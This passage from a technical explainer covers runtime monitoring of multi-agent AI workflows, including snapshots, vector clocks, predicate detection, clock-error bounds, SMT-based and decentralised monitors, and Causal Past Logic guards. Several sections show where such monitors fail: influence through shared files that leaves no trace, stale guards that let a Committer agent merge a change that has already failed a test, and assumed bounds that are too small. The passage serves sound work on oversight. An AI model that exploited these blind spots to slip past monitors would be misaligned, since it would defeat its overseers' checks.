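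The algorithm assumes that channels deliver every message in the order sent, after a finite but possibly long delay. An agent that starts the snapshot must be able to send messages to every other agent, directly or through others. Each agent must also process the markers it receives, so the snapshot is incomplete if an agent shuts down with a marker unread. With AI agents, the software that runs the model could do the recording without involving the model. A monitor then collects the recordings from all the agents.

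Suppose the events of the handover really occurred in the order e1, e2, f1, f2, e3, f3, and agent 1 starts a snapshot right after e1.

1. Agent 1 records that it holds the token and that the order database is online. It sends a marker to agent 2, and then the token (e2).
2. Agent 2 sends its report (f1). The marker arrives next, ahead of the token. Agent 2 records that it has no token and that the backup is online, records the channel from agent 1 as empty, and sends a marker back.
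3. Agent 2 receives the token (f2). Agent 1 receives the report (e3) and then agent 2's marker. The report arrived after agent 1 had recorded its own state, so agent 1 records it as a message in transit.

The result is the cut (1, 1), in which agent 1 holds the one token and one report is on its way. This state is consistent, but the run never passed through it, because agent 1 had already sent the token when agent 2 sent the report.

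If agent 2 starts the snapshot instead, right after f1, it records that it has no token. The token then arrives before agent 1's marker, so agent 2 records it as in transit. Agent 1 records its state after sending the token, so the snapshot again contains exactly one token.

Chandy and Lamport prove that the run could have gone from the state in which the snapshot began, through the recorded state, to the state in which the snapshot ended. Their proof reorders the events. In the snapshot that agent 1 started, e2 comes after agent 1's recording and f1 comes before agent 2's, but e2 occurred before f1. Swapping the two gives e1, f1, e2, f2, e3, f3, which passes through the recorded state (1, 1) and ends in the same state as the real run.

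Such a swap is always possible. Only a message sent in the earlier event and received in the later one could prevent it, and no such message can exist, because the marker would have arrived first and the recipient would have recorded its state before receiving the message. Repeating the swap moves every event that belongs before the recording ahead of every event that belongs after it.

### Conditions that last and conditions that pass

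A condition is stable if, once true, it stays true whatever the system does next. A leaked secret is an example, because no later event makes the outsider forget the fifth salary. Total spending above the budget is another, if nobody gives refunds.

A deadlock is also stable, at least until someone breaks it. Agent 1 may be waiting for the token while agent 2, which holds it, waits for a reply from agent 1. If that reply is already on its way, the agents will soon continue, and a monitor that ignores messages in transit would report a deadlock that doesn't exist.

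A snapshot is good enough for detecting a stable condition, one that stays true once it becomes true, even if the recorded state never occurred. If the condition holds in the recorded state, it also holds when the snapshot ends, because the run could have gone from the recorded state to the final one, so an alarm is always correct. If the condition does not hold in the recorded state, it did not hold when the snapshot began, because it would have persisted, but it may have become true since then. A monitor that repeats its snapshots will detect a leak no later than the first complete snapshot that begins after the leak.

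The guarantee does not help with a condition that comes and goes, such as "both databases are offline". The outage may begin and end between two snapshots, and a snapshot can also show both databases offline when they were never offline at the same time.

Suppose the agents work without a token. Agent 1 starts a snapshot at 10:00:01, while its order database is down, and brings the database back at 10:00:02. Agent 2 takes the backup offline at 10:00:04 and receives the snapshot marker at 10:00:05. The snapshot shows both databases offline, although the outages were two seconds apart. It would be wrong to report that the databases were down together, but the alarm still has some value, because the outages would have overlapped if agent 1 had been slightly slower, and nothing in the agents' messages prevented that.

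Rewording the condition as "both databases have been offline together at some time" makes it stable, but a snapshot still can't detect it, because neither agent's state contains that fact. A monitor has to search the consistent cuts for one in which both databases are offline.

### Influence that leaves no message

Vector clocks and snapshots both rely on recorded messages. Fidge assumes that agents influence one another only through the signals they send. Schwarz and Mattern exclude shared memory, as do Chandy and Lamport. In an earlier example from Lamport, someone makes a request on one computer, then telephones a friend in another city, who makes a request on a different computer. The system may place the friend's request first because it has no record of the call.

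For AI agents, the equivalent of the telephone call may be a shared file, a database, or a cache that gives one agent an answer computed for another. Suppose agent 1 hands over the token by writing "agent 2 holds the token" in a shared file (e2), and agent 2 reads the file (f2). If the file stores no clock with the entry, agent 2 has no clock to merge, so f2 gets [0, 2] and f3 gets [0, 3]. All four cuts that the token had ruled out now look consistent, including (0, 3), in which both databases are offline. The monitor would warn of a double outage that the token had prevented.

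Snapshots fail in the same way. No marker travels through the file, so a snapshot can combine agent 1's state before it writes the file with agent 2's state after it reads the file, and the snapshot again shows two tokens. The proof no longer holds either, because a swap may now put the read before the write.

Missing links can also hide a violation. In the payment example, the second reviewer had read the first one's verdict in a shared notes file. The vector clocks did not record that read, so the two verdicts appear concurrent, and a monitor that treats concurrent events as independent would accept the reviews.

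The wholesaler can fix this by making its storage attach clocks. Each entry then carries the vector clock of the agent that wrote it, and every agent that reads the entry merges that clock into its own, as if it had come in a message. With this change f2 gets [2, 2] again. The fix fits Lamport's definition, which allows a computer's memory units to count as separate processes. The storage software has to support it, which a company can arrange for its own database but not for a public website. The package repository in the July breach didn't attach clocks, so the investigators had to match messages to transcripts afterwards.

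Closely synchronised clocks are a partial substitute. Let ε be the most by which any two clocks disagree, κ the largest error in a clock's rate, and μ a lower bound on the time an influence needs to get from one agent to another by any route. Lamport shows that an event always gets an earlier timestamp than anything it influences elsewhere if

ε / (1 − κ) ≤ μ.

For ordinary crystal clocks κ is at most about one in a million, so the clocks just have to differ by less than the shortest time in which one agent can affect another. If an entry in the shared file takes at least five milliseconds to reach another agent, the clocks must agree to within about five milliseconds. The monitor could then rule out the false double outage from timestamps alone, because e1 would always have an earlier timestamp than f3. It could not tell from timestamps whether the second reviewer had read the first one's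 verdict, since two independent reviews can also take place one after the other.

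## How does a monitor decide whether a forbidden joint state occurred?

The agents' traces usually allow several orders of events, and a forbidden joint state may occur in some of those orders but not in others. In 1991 Cooper and Marzullo defined two verdicts. A condition *possibly* held if at least one order consistent with the record passes through a state where it is true, and *definitely* held if every consistent order does. Predicate detection means deciding whether a condition possibly held, that is, whether some consistent cut of the recorded run satisfies it.

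Checking whether an arbitrary condition occurred can take far too long to be useful. But a monitor can quickly check conditions that combine one local fact about each agent, and many safety rules have that form.

### Possibly and definitely

Suppose two of the wholesaler's agents edit the same price list. They must never have write access at the same time, because one could overwrite the other's changes. They take turns by passing a token, as in the database example, but the price list doesn't check who holds it. An access log would be enough to show whether both agents had write access at once, but the price list doesn't keep one, so the monitor has only the two agents' traces. Each agent takes two turns, and agent 2 starts its second turn without waiting for the token.

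| | Agent 1 | Clock | Agent 2 | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event 1 | Gets write access | [1, 0] | Receives the token and gets write access | [2, 1] |
| Event 2 | Gives up access and sends the token | [2, 0] | Gives up access and returns the token | [2, 2] |
| Event 3 | Receives the token and gets write access | [3, 2] | Gets write access without the token | [2, 3] |
| Event 4 | Gives up access | [4, 2] | Gives up access | [2, 4] |

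There are 25 ways to choose a point in each trace, and 13 of them are consistent cuts:

```
            (0,0)
              |
            (1,0)
              |
            (2,0)
              |
            (2,1)
              |
            (2,2)
            /   \
        (3,2)   (2,3)
        /   \   /   \
    (4,2)   (3,3)   (2,4)
        \   /   \   /
        (4,3)   (3,4)
            \   /
            (4,4)
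```

Both agents have write access only in the cut (3, 3). Four of the six paths from top to bottom go through it. The path along the left edge avoids it because agent 1 finishes its second turn before agent 2 starts, and the path along the right edge avoids it because agent 2 finishes first. So the agents possibly, but not definitely, had write access at the same time.

Now suppose that during its second turn each agent tells the other which prices it is changing, and gives up access only after receiving the other's message. Then neither agent can finish before the other has started. This rules out both outer paths, so the agents definitely had access together.

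If the record includes every influence between the agents, the real order of events is one of the orders it allows. A condition that "definitely" held therefore did occur, and any condition that occurred "possibly" held. A monitor that acts only on "definitely" raises no false alarms, but it would accept the run in the table even if the two agents did overwrite each other's prices. A safety monitor should normally act on "possibly", so that it catches every occurrence.

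The drawback is a lot of false alarms when agents rarely communicate. If one agent edits the list on Monday and the other on Thursday, with no message in between, their turns are concurrent and the verdict is "possibly". Like the snapshot's false alarm about the two databases, this one can still reveal missing coordination. Tekken Valapil, Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues (2017), in *Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems using SMT Solvers*, call such a fault a latent bug and suggest fixing it with stronger synchronisation or added delays. But halting the agents at every such alarm would disrupt their work, so it may be better to stop them immediately only after a "definitely" and investigate a "possibly" further.

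If the wholesaler needs to be sure that a desirable condition held, such as all agents being idle at some moment, it should rely on "definitely" instead.

### Too many cuts to search

Cooper and Marzullo's method is essentially a direct search through the cuts, as Stoller, Unnikrishnan and Liu (2000) explain. To test for "possibly", a monitor starts from the empty cut, adds one event at a time in every permitted way, and stops if it finds a bad cut. To test for "definitely", it continues only from cuts that are not bad. If it can't reach the final cut this way, every order passes through a bad cut.

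There can be too many cuts to check one by one. With *n* agents and *m* events each, there are (*m* + 1)ⁿ ways to choose one point in each trace, and if the agents exchange no messages, every choice is a consistent cut. Ten agents with ten events each can have 11¹⁰ cuts, about 26 billion. With 1,200 agents, roughly the number on the July message board, even one event each could give 2¹²⁰⁰ cuts, a number with 362 digits. Messages rule out many cuts, but agents that work separately send few messages.

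### A fast method for conjunctions

A conjunctive condition has one part for each agent, and all the parts must be true together. "Agent 1 has write access and agent 2 has write access" is an example, and a monitor can check each part from one agent's trace. In 1994 Garg and Waldecker published an algorithm that detects such conditions without listing the cuts. In terms of turns, meaning the periods in which an agent's own part is true, it works as follows:

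1. List each agent's turns in order.
2. Compare the earliest remaining turns of all the agents.
3. If one of these turns ended before another began, in the sense of happened-before, discard the one that ended and take that agent's next turn. Then compare again.
4. If an agent has no turns left, the condition did not hold in any consistent cut. If none of the current turns ended before another began, the condition possibly held.

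Vector clocks make the comparison quick. Agent 1's turn ended before agent 2's began if the first entry in the clock at agent 2's start is at least the number of the event that ended agent 1's turn. In the example, the algorithm needs three rounds:

| Turns compared | What the clocks show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's first, agent 2's first | Agent 2 starts at [2, 1], so agent 1's event 2 came earlier. | Discard agent 1's first turn. |
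| Agent 1's second, agent 2's first | Agent 1 starts at [3, 2], so agent 2's event 2 came earlier. | Discard agent 2's first turn. |
| Agent 1's second, agent 2's second | The turns start at [3, 2] and [2, 3], so neither start comes after the other agent's event 4. | Report that the condition possibly held. |

Taking the larger number for each agent from the two starting clocks gives the bad cut, (3, 3).

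The algorithm can safely discard agent 1's turn if that turn ended before agent 2's current turn began. In that case, it also ended before any of agent 2's later turns began. The algorithm has already ruled out agent 2's earlier turns, so agent 1's turn can't be part of any bad cut.

The final report is also correct. The events that start the remaining turns, together with everything that happened before them, form a consistent cut in which every agent has started its turn. An agent's turn could be over in this cut only if its end happened before the start of another agent's turn, and the last comparison ruled that out. The argument works for any number of agents, although the algorithm compares turns only in pairs.

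The cut the monitor finds is also the earliest one. If two cuts satisfy a conjunctive condition, taking the earlier position for each agent gives a cut that also satisfies it, because each agent's position comes from a cut in which its own part of the condition was true. An investigator therefore gets the shortest history that leads to the forbidden state.

Rohan Garg (2020), in *Fast and Work-Optimal Parallel Algorithms for Predicate Detection*, puts the number of operations on the order of *mn*² for *n* processes with at most *m* states each. There are at most *mn* states to consider, and the algorithm compares each with those of the *n* − 1 other processes. For ten agents with ten states each, that is about a thousand comparisons. In the worst case, the number of comparisons any algorithm needs grows at the same rate. The method also works during a run, because it only needs the front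 of each agent's list, though it may have to wait for an agent that has not reported yet.

Garg and Waldecker also found an efficient test for "definitely". For two agents, the monitor searches for a pair of turns that each began before the other ended, as when the agents exchanged messages about their prices.

A monitor can use the same algorithm for any condition built from local facts with "and", "or" and "not". It rewrites the condition as a list of conjunctions joined by "or" and tests each conjunction for "possibly". The list can be long. A computer can handle the 719,400 pairs needed for "at least two of 1,200 agents have write access", but "at least 25 of 50 agents have write access" becomes more than 126 trillion conjunctions.

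### Why general conditions are hard

Chase and Garg showed in 1998 that predicate detection for arbitrary conditions is NP-complete. A fast algorithm for it could therefore be used to solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

Tekken Valapil and colleagues retell the proof that predicate detection is NP-complete. It uses *n* agents that exchange no messages, each with a variable that starts as false and becomes true at the agent's only event. Each agent can be before or after its event independently of the others, so each of the 2ⁿ combinations of true and false corresponds to one consistent cut. The forbidden condition can be any logical formula with these *n* variables. Deciding whether some consistent cut satisfies it is then the same as deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies the formula,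 which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. Predicate detection is also in NP, because anyone given a suitable cut can check it quickly.

Even a conjunction can be hard to detect if the cut must contain exactly *k* events, a problem studied in *Parallel Algorithms for Equilevel Predicates* (2023). Suppose agent *i*'s part is true at the start and again after *xᵢ* events, and at no other time. A suitable cut then exists only if some of the numbers *xᵢ* add up to *k*. This is the subset sum problem, which is also NP-complete when the numbers can be large.

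Most practical safety rules are less awkward. Chauhan, Garg and colleagues (2013), in *A Distributed Abstraction Algorithm for Online Predicate Detection*, describe several classes that remain tractable:

- For stable conditions, repeated snapshots are enough.
- For linear conditions, whenever a cut is not bad, there is an agent that must move forward before any bad cut can follow. A monitor that can identify this agent advances it and never has to branch.
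- Regular conditions are linear conditions with more structure. If two cuts satisfy one, so do the cuts formed by taking the smaller or the larger number for each agent. They include all conjunctions, and also limits such as "at most three messages from agent 1 to agent 2 are in transit".
- Relational conditions compare a total with a limit, such as combined spending above €10,000.

These classes also help with harder conditions. A monitor can use the easy part of a condition to build a slice, a reduced version of the run that keeps every cut satisfying that part and as few others as possible. In an example from Chauhan and colleagues, the condition combines two limits on single variables with a formula that multiplies the values of two processes. Slicing on the limits reduces the search from 28 cuts to 6, and the monitor tests the formula only on those 6. *Techniques and Applications of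 Computation Slicing* reports exponential reductions in time and memory in experiments, but computing the slice for an arbitrary condition is NP-complete.

### A bound on clock error

The monitor raises the false alarm about Monday and Thursday because it ignores the clocks. Under partial synchrony, clocks disagree by at most a known bound ε. So if two events' timestamps differ by more than ε, the happened-before relation can also order the event with the earlier timestamp first. Even if ε is an hour, this puts Monday's turn before Thursday's, and the monitor no longer raises the alarm.

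When events are close together, messages and clocks can each rule out orders that the other leaves open. In an example from Tekken Valapil and colleagues, process 1 uses a shared resource from time 45 to 50 and process 2 uses it from 55 to 60. If the clocks can differ by more than 5, both may have used it at once. But if process 1 sends a message at 51 and process 2 receives it at 54, process 1 must have finished before process 2 started, no matter how inaccurate the clocks are.

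*Detecting Global Predicates in Distributed Systems with Clocks* (Stoller, 2000) uses clocks to add another verdict, that a condition definitely held in one specific joint state. The price list example shows the idea even without clocks, because all six paths go through (2, 2), where neither agent has write access. *Precision, Recall, and Sensitivity of Monitoring Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (Yingchareonthawornchai, Nguyen and colleagues, 2016) reports that detection time with clocks can grow only linearly with the number of events per process, if events are far enough apart compared with the clock error. It still grows exponentially with the number of processes.

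Another option is to slow the system down. Google's Spanner database keeps transactions from overlapping while their order is uncertain, which leaves far fewer orders for a monitor to consider. This could be practical for AI agents where a short pause before each write doesn't matter.

### Leaving the search to a solver

Tekken Valapil and colleagues turn the whole question into a set of constraints and pass it to an SMT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying all the constraints or proves that there are none. For each process *i*, the solver must choose a time *lᵢ* and a value *vᵢ*, which is true if the process is using the resource. There are four kinds of constraint:

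- The chosen times differ by at most ε.
- If process 2's time is at or after the receipt of a message from process 1, process 1's time is after the sending. Every other message gets a constraint of the same kind.
- Each *vᵢ* matches what process *i* reported for the chosen time.
- The forbidden condition is true, which here means that *v*₁ and *v*₂ are both true.

In the example, *v*₁ is true only if *l*₁ is at least 45 and below 50, and *v*₂ only if *l*₂ is at least 55 and below 60. The times therefore differ by more than 5, so a solution exists only if ε is greater than 5. The message also requires *l*₁ to be greater than 51 if *l*₂ is at least 54. That contradicts *l*₁ being below 50, so there is no solution for any ε.

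The timestamps come from hybrid logical clocks, which combine the highest clock reading that has reached a process with a small counter. Unlike vector clock timestamps, these timestamps don't get longer as the number of processes grows, but the monitor needs a separate report of each message.

The solver's answer is correct if the constraints are right, and it can check any condition that can be written in its input language, including "exactly five agents have access". The problem is still NP-complete, so some cases may take very long. However, the hardness proof under partial synchrony requires every process to change its variable within the same interval of length ε, which may rarely happen in real systems.

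Tekken Valapil and colleagues tested the method on ten simulated processes whose clocks differed by up to 10 milliseconds. The solver, Z3, ran on an ordinary laptop-class computer and checked one second of activity at a time. It took longer when processes sent more messages or their variables changed more often. A program with a deliberate timing error in its use of a shared resource was easier to check than randomly generated activity. If checking one second of activity takes three seconds, the monitor needs three machines to keep up, and its verdicts arrive about three seconds late. That delay may be acceptable for a monitor that raises alarms, but not for one that must approve each write before it goes through.

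### When the assumed bound is wrong

The accuracy of a monitor's verdicts depends on its value for ε, the bound on clock error. Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues measured the effect of a wrong value by simulating processes whose local conditions became true with a fixed probability β at each clock tick. They ran a monitor that ignored the clocks and searched for cuts in which all the conditions were true, then counted how many of these cuts were impossible given the real bound.

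With β at 1% and a real bound of 200 ticks, 43.71% of the reported cuts were impossible with 5 processes and 93.51% with 20. This share falls quickly when the conditions are true more often. With 20 processes, it was 4.68% with β at 3% and 0.08% with β at 5%.

A simple formula explains these figures. If each condition lasts for one tick, the chance that a reported cut is possible is

(1 − (1 − β)^ε)^(*n* − 1).

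After one process's condition is true, the probability that another process's condition is true at none of the following ε ticks is (1 − β)^ε. A report is correct only if each of the other *n* − 1 processes has its condition true at one or more of those ticks. For two processes with a β of 1%, the formula gives about 13% false reports when the bound ε is 200 ticks and about 90% when it is 10. A monitor that ignores clocks therefore does worst when the clocks are closely synchronized, because that is when it discards the most information.

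Reports can change abruptly from mostly false to mostly correct as the real bound increases. For 50 processes whose conditions are true about once a second, most reports are false if the bound is below about 3 seconds, and most are correct if it is above about 6 seconds. With more processes, this range is narrower relative to the bound.

A monitor that does use clocks can assume too large or too small a bound. If the bound is too large, the monitor finds every possible violation but also reports impossible ones. If it is too small, every report is correct but some violations go unreported. For 20 processes, a β of 1% and a real bound of 200 ticks, the study's formulas give these results:

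| Assumed bound | Share of reports that are correct | Share of possible violations found |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ticks | 100% | About 0.3% |
| 200 ticks | 100% | 100% |
| 400 ticks | About 9% | 100% |

Yingchareonthawornchai and colleagues advise accepting false reports when a condition is rare and missing it would be serious. Most forbidden joint states fit that description, so the wholesaler should choose a generous bound. The exact percentages probably won't carry over to AI agents, whose actions come in bursts and last much longer than one tick. In the simulations, longer-lasting conditions produced fewer false reports. A report counts as correct if the agents could have been in the forbidden state, given the real clock error, even if they never were.

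### Faster monitors that leave some questions open

Solvers can be too slow for live use, so later work runs a quick, rough check first. *Efficient Two-Layered Monitor for Partially Synchronous Distributed Systems* (Tekken Valapil, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2020) describes a monitor whose first layer considers every state each process had within ε of a given time. For common kinds of condition, this layer misses no forbidden states, but it raises false alarms. A solver then checks only the cases that layer flags. Using both layers reduced the computing resources needed for monitoring by 85 to 95%.

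*Approximate Distributed Monitoring under Partial Synchrony* (Bonakdarpour, Momtaz and colleagues, 2024) goes further and approximates the possible orders themselves. A change that an agent logs at time *t* occurred somewhere between *t* − ε and *t* + ε. The monitor divides time at the ends of these intervals. For each segment, it lists what each agent's value could have done, such as stay at 0, stay at 1 or change from 0 to 1. It then combines the agents' lists without checking that the choices for different segments are consistent. The result includes every possible order but also some impossible ones, such as one in which a single change occurs twice.

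The monitor reports that a rule held if it holds in every combination, and that the agents broke it if it fails in every combination. Otherwise it gives no verdict. Its verdicts are always right, because the real run is one of the combinations. For the rule "the two agents never have write access together", a reported violation means that they definitely had access together, while a missing verdict means only that they might have. A safety monitor has to treat a missing verdict as an alarm, so the approximation causes more false alarms.

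In tests from an extended version of the work, the approximate monitor was between 2,320 and 397,000 times faster than an exact solver-based one on randomly generated traces, excluding cases where the exact monitor ran out of time. To check one second of flight data from up to four drones that had to keep apart, the exact monitor took up to 322 seconds when it finished, and it twice exceeded its 360-second limit. The fastest variant of the approximate monitor took at most 16 milliseconds.

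The approximate monitor appeared accurate on rules without deadlines, but mainly because the values at the start or end of many random traces already determined the verdict. On the remaining traces, it reached no verdict in about half the cases where the exact monitor did. For two rules that required a response within a time limit, it gave no verdict on 69% and 75% of the real violations.

Running the exact monitor only when the approximate one gives no verdict preserves accuracy, but it reduced total time by only 21.4%. The approximate monitor gave no verdict on a third of the traces, and these accounted for 78.6% of the exact monitor's work. The two-layered monitor of 2020 saved much more, probably in part because its test program was easier for the first layer to handle. The gain for AI agents would depend on how often their traces contain cases too close for the approximate monitor to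 decide.

The monitor from Bonakdarpour and colleagues has another limitation when agents coordinate by message, because it orders events only by each agent's own sequence and by the clocks. If the wholesaler's agents pass the token in less time than the clock error, the monitor can't use the token to rule out a forbidden joint state.

For live use, the extended version adds a method that processes data as it arrives and keeps only the recent part of the record it may still need. In the tests, it took less than two milliseconds on average to process each new portion of data, and this time hardly changed as the runs got longer.

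### Rules about more than one moment

Some rules about order can be checked by looking for a single forbidden joint state. The rule "copy the invoices before deleting the account" is broken exactly when some cut shows that one agent has deleted the account and the other has not yet copied the invoices. Each of these two conditions depends on only one agent's state, so the algorithm for conjunctions can find the violation.

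Other rules depend on the path through the cuts. In the price-list run, (4, 2) and (2, 4) are both possible, but no order of events passes through both. A monitor that looked for them separately could report a sequence that could not have happened. To avoid this, the monitor has to track which stages of the rule could have been reached by the time the run arrives at each cut. Different orders leading to the same cut may reach different stages, so the same record can give different verdicts for different orders.

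When a property includes a deadline, the exact time of each event matters too. *Distributed Runtime Verification of Metric Temporal Properties for Cross-Chain Protocols* (Ganguly, Xue and colleagues, 2022) studies trades between two blockchains, each with its own clock. In its example, Bob may not collect his asset until Alice has collected hers, which she must do within eight time units. With a clock error of up to two units, an event recorded at time 3 could have occurred at 2, 3 or 4.

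The monitor divides the record into segments and uses a solver to work out what the rule still requires after each one. After the first segment, Alice has either three or four units left, depending on when the earlier events actually occurred. By the end of the second segment, the run meets the four-unit version of the rule but breaks the three-unit version, so the monitor reports both verdicts.

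Ganguly and colleagues conclude that designers should not set deadlines close to the size of the clock error. If the wholesaler's clocks can disagree by a second, a monitor can't reliably enforce "cancel within two seconds", but it can enforce "cancel within an hour", except for the few cancellations that arrive within about a second of the deadline.

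## Can the agents' own monitors do this without a central observer?

The methods described so far send every agent's trace to one place. In decentralised monitoring, each agent has its own monitor, and the monitors share what they have observed, often by attaching it to messages the agents already send. This works well for rules about what must have happened before an agent acts, but badly when two agents collide without hearing from each other. Several proofs also show that no group of such monitors can check certain other rules.

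### Attaching observations to messages

*Efficient decentralized monitoring of safety in distributed systems* (Sen, Vardhan and colleagues, 2004) introduced a notation for rules that belong to one process but refer to the states of others. In such a rule, another process's state means the latest one that could have influenced the rule's own process through messages. Each monitor keeps a table, called a knowledge vector, of the latest values it has received and attaches it to its process's ordinary messages.

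The wholesaler could use this to enforce its rule about copying the invoices before deleting a closed account. When the archive agent has finished copying, its table records this. The table reaches the accounts agent with the next message, directly or through other agents, and the accounts agent's monitor then permits the deletion. If no message arrives, the monitor keeps blocking the deletion even if the copy exists, which delays the deletion but loses no invoices.

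*Decentralised LTL monitoring* (Bauer and Falcone, 2011) lets the monitors send messages of their own. LTL (linear temporal logic) is a notation for rules about sequences of events, with operators such as "at every step" and "at some later step". At each step, a monitor replaces the parts of the rule that it can observe with true or false. It turns the parts it cannot observe into questions about the past, then sends the whole remaining rule to a monitor that can answer the most urgent question.

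In their example, monitors A, B and C have to detect a step at which events *a*, *b* and *c* all occur. Each monitor can observe only its own event. Suppose all three events occur at step 1:

1. At step 1, C observes *c* and asks A whether *a* and *b* occurred at that step.
2. At step 2, A finds *a* in its stored record and passes the question about *b* to B.
3. At step 3, B finds *b* in its record and reports that the condition held.

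The verdict arrives two steps late. Bauer and Falcone prove that with *n* monitors the delay is never more than *n* steps. They also prove that every verdict is correct, and that whenever a central monitor would have reached a verdict, at least one of the monitors eventually reaches the same one. Each monitor only has to store its last *n* events.

They compared this with a central monitor on 1,000 randomly generated rules for three components. The decentralised monitors sent 24 to 28% as many messages and took about half a step longer on average. On common types of rule, such as "this never happens", they sent about 8% as many. But the central monitor received a message from every component at every step, even if nothing had changed, so a less wasteful central monitor would narrow the gap. The decentralised monitors' messages can also get long, because the rewritten rule may grow with the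 number of events. *On the Monitoring of Decentralized Specifications* (El-Hokayem and Falcone, 2018) replaces the growing rule with a data structure of predictable size.

A bigger obstacle for AI agents is that the method needs all components to move in common steps, with every message arriving by the next step. Car and aircraft electronics can work this way, but a model's answer or a tool call can take from a second to an hour, so each step would have to be long. With steps of one minute and 1,200 agents, the bound on the delay is 20 hours.

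### Causal Past Logic

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) applies the approach of Sen and colleagues, which needs no common steps, to AI agents. The logic is part of ZipperGen, an open-source framework that derives each agent's program from a single workflow written by a programmer. The logic's formulas serve as guards, conditions that an agent's program evaluates to choose a branch or decide whether to repeat a loop, so a guard can stop an action before it happens.

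A guard can refer to the following, besides the agent's own variables:

- @A.*x* is the value of variable *x* at the latest event of agent A that is causally visible, meaning that it happened before the current event or is the current event.
- @A(*φ*) is true if the formula *φ* holds at that same event of A.
- Y*φ* is true if *φ* held at the agent's own previous event.
- *φ* S *ψ*, read "*φ* since *ψ*", is true if *ψ* held at some event of the agent, up to and including the current one, and *φ* has held at every event after it.

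If no event of A is visible yet, any condition that depends on A is false. Formulas can also be nested, so that @B(@A(*φ*)) refers to the latest event of A that was visible to B, which may be older than the latest one visible to the agent evaluating the guard. Nesting would let the wholesaler's payment agent check whether the second reviewer had received the first reviewer's verdict before giving its own, provided the verdict travelled in a message the monitors could track.

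Bollig's main example is a code review. A TestRunner agent tests a proposed change to a program, a Security agent looks for vulnerabilities, and a Committer agent decides whether to merge the change. An Orchestrator agent distributes the work and tells the Committer when a change, called a candidate, is ready. The part of the Committer's guard that concerns testing is:

```
@TestRunner.candidate = candidate
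and
@TestRunner( (status ≠ failed and status ≠ pending)
             S status = passed )
```

The first line checks that the TestRunner's latest visible work was on the candidate the Committer is about to merge. Without this check, a pass for an earlier version could justify merging a later one. The second requires a pass with no failure or restart after it. The guard has two matching conditions for the Security agent.

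Here is a possible run from the TestRunner's side:

| TestRunner's event | Status | "Since" condition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Starts work on candidate 7 | pending | False |
| 2. Required tests pass | passed | True |
| 3. Sends a report to the Committer | passed | True |
| 4. Starts additional tests | checking | True |
| 5. An additional test fails | failed | False |
| 6. Sends an update to the Committer | failed | False |

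The Committer receives the report from event 3 and then the Orchestrator's proposal to merge candidate 7, while the update from event 6 is still in transit. The latest TestRunner event visible to the Committer is event 3, where the "since" condition is true, so the Committer merges a change that has already failed a test.

### How the monitor computes a guard

The Committer's monitor does not need the TestRunner's history to evaluate this guard. It keeps a vector clock, a table with the truth value of every part of every guard at each agent's latest visible event, and a second table with the values of the variables that guards read from other agents. At each event of its agent, the monitor does the following:

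1. If the event is the receipt of a message, it compares the message's vector clock with its own. For each agent about which the message has newer information, it copies that agent's rows from the message into its own tables. It then merges the clocks.
2. It saves its own agent's current truth values as the "previous" ones.
3. It adds one to its agent's entry in the clock and updates the agent's variables.
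4. It evaluates every part of every guard, taking information about other agents from the tables, and stores the results in its agent's row.
5. If the event is the sending of a message, it attaches the clock and both tables.

The "since" operator needs only one stored value, which is whether *φ* S *ψ* was true at the previous event. *φ* S *ψ* is true now exactly when *ψ* is true now, or *φ* is true now and *φ* S *ψ* was true at the previous event. At event 4 in the table, for example, the condition is still true because it was true at event 3 and the status is "checking", which is neither "failed" nor "pending".

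Messages may arrive out of order. If the update about the failure arrives before the earlier report, the Committer's clock already covers six of the TestRunner's events when the report arrives. The report covers only three, so the monitor doesn't copy rows from it, and the failure stays on record.

Bollig proves that, at every event, the value a monitor computes for a guard equals the guard's true value. The proof goes through the events one by one and shows that each row always describes the latest visible event of its agent. The only difficult case is the receipt of a message, when the sender and the receiver may each have a record of agent B's events. Both records cover B's events from the first up to some point, so the longer record contains the shorter one, and the monitor keeps the longer record's row. Bollig also verified the theorem in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs,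 but this check does not cover the Python program that runs the monitors.

The monitors add little work in small groups. These are some of Bollig's measurements on a laptop processor:

| Guard | Time to process a received message | Monitor data per message |
|---|---|---|
| Code review with 4 agents | 0.07 ms | 1.2 KB |
| 16 comparisons, 2 agents | 0.15 ms | 1.1 KB |
| 16 comparisons, 32 agents | 0.56 ms | 17 KB |
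| 128 comparisons of 128 variables, 8 agents | 2.9 ms | 58 KB |

The times leave out encoding and sending the messages, but they are tiny compared with the seconds a language model often takes to answer. Message size matters more because it grows with the number of agents. If it kept growing at the rate seen between 2 and 32 agents, each message among 1,200 agents would carry about 0.6 MB. Sen and colleagues reduced the amount of data by tracking only the processes a rule mentions, and Bollig notes that his monitors could do the same.

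Someone also has to write the guards. Bollig asked GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, to produce two small workflows from short descriptions, three times each. All six final versions gave the right results. In one run, the model first misplaced the "since" operator, so that it applied to the wrong agent's history, but the model found the mistake with its own tests. The code review guard depends on matching results to the right candidate, which neither task required.

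### Was the merge the right decision?

Bollig points out that a monitor reading a log ordered by sending time would have detected the failure and blocked the merge. The Committer's verdict is correct only for the information that had reached the Committer. If the wholesaler's rule is "never merge a change that has failed a test", this run broke it. The correctness theorem doesn't change that, because it is about a weaker rule.

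But no other monitor that reads only the Committer's trace could have done better. The Committer receives the same messages whether the additional test has failed or is still running, so a monitor that permits the merge in one case has to permit it in the other. A central log helps only if the record of the failure reaches it, and its response reaches the Committer, before the merge.

Several measures can make the merge safer. If the Committer knows the longest time a message can take, it can wait that long after receiving the proposal, which ensures that it receives any failure the TestRunner reported before the proposal arrived. The TestRunner can wait to report a pass until it has finished all its tests. The Committer can also ask for a final confirmation, after which the TestRunner starts no new tests until the merge is complete. Where a merge is easy to undo, reversing it when a failure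 report arrives may be enough.

Some guards don't have this weakness. The rule about copying invoices depends on a stable fact, because invoices stay copied unless someone deletes them from the archive. Once the accounts agent has been told that the invoices were copied, it can rely on that however old the message is, so a delay can only make it wait. A guard that depends on no problem having occurred can give the wrong answer when reports of problems are delayed. The merge guard combines a stable condition, "the tests passed", with one that can stop being true, "nothing has failed since".

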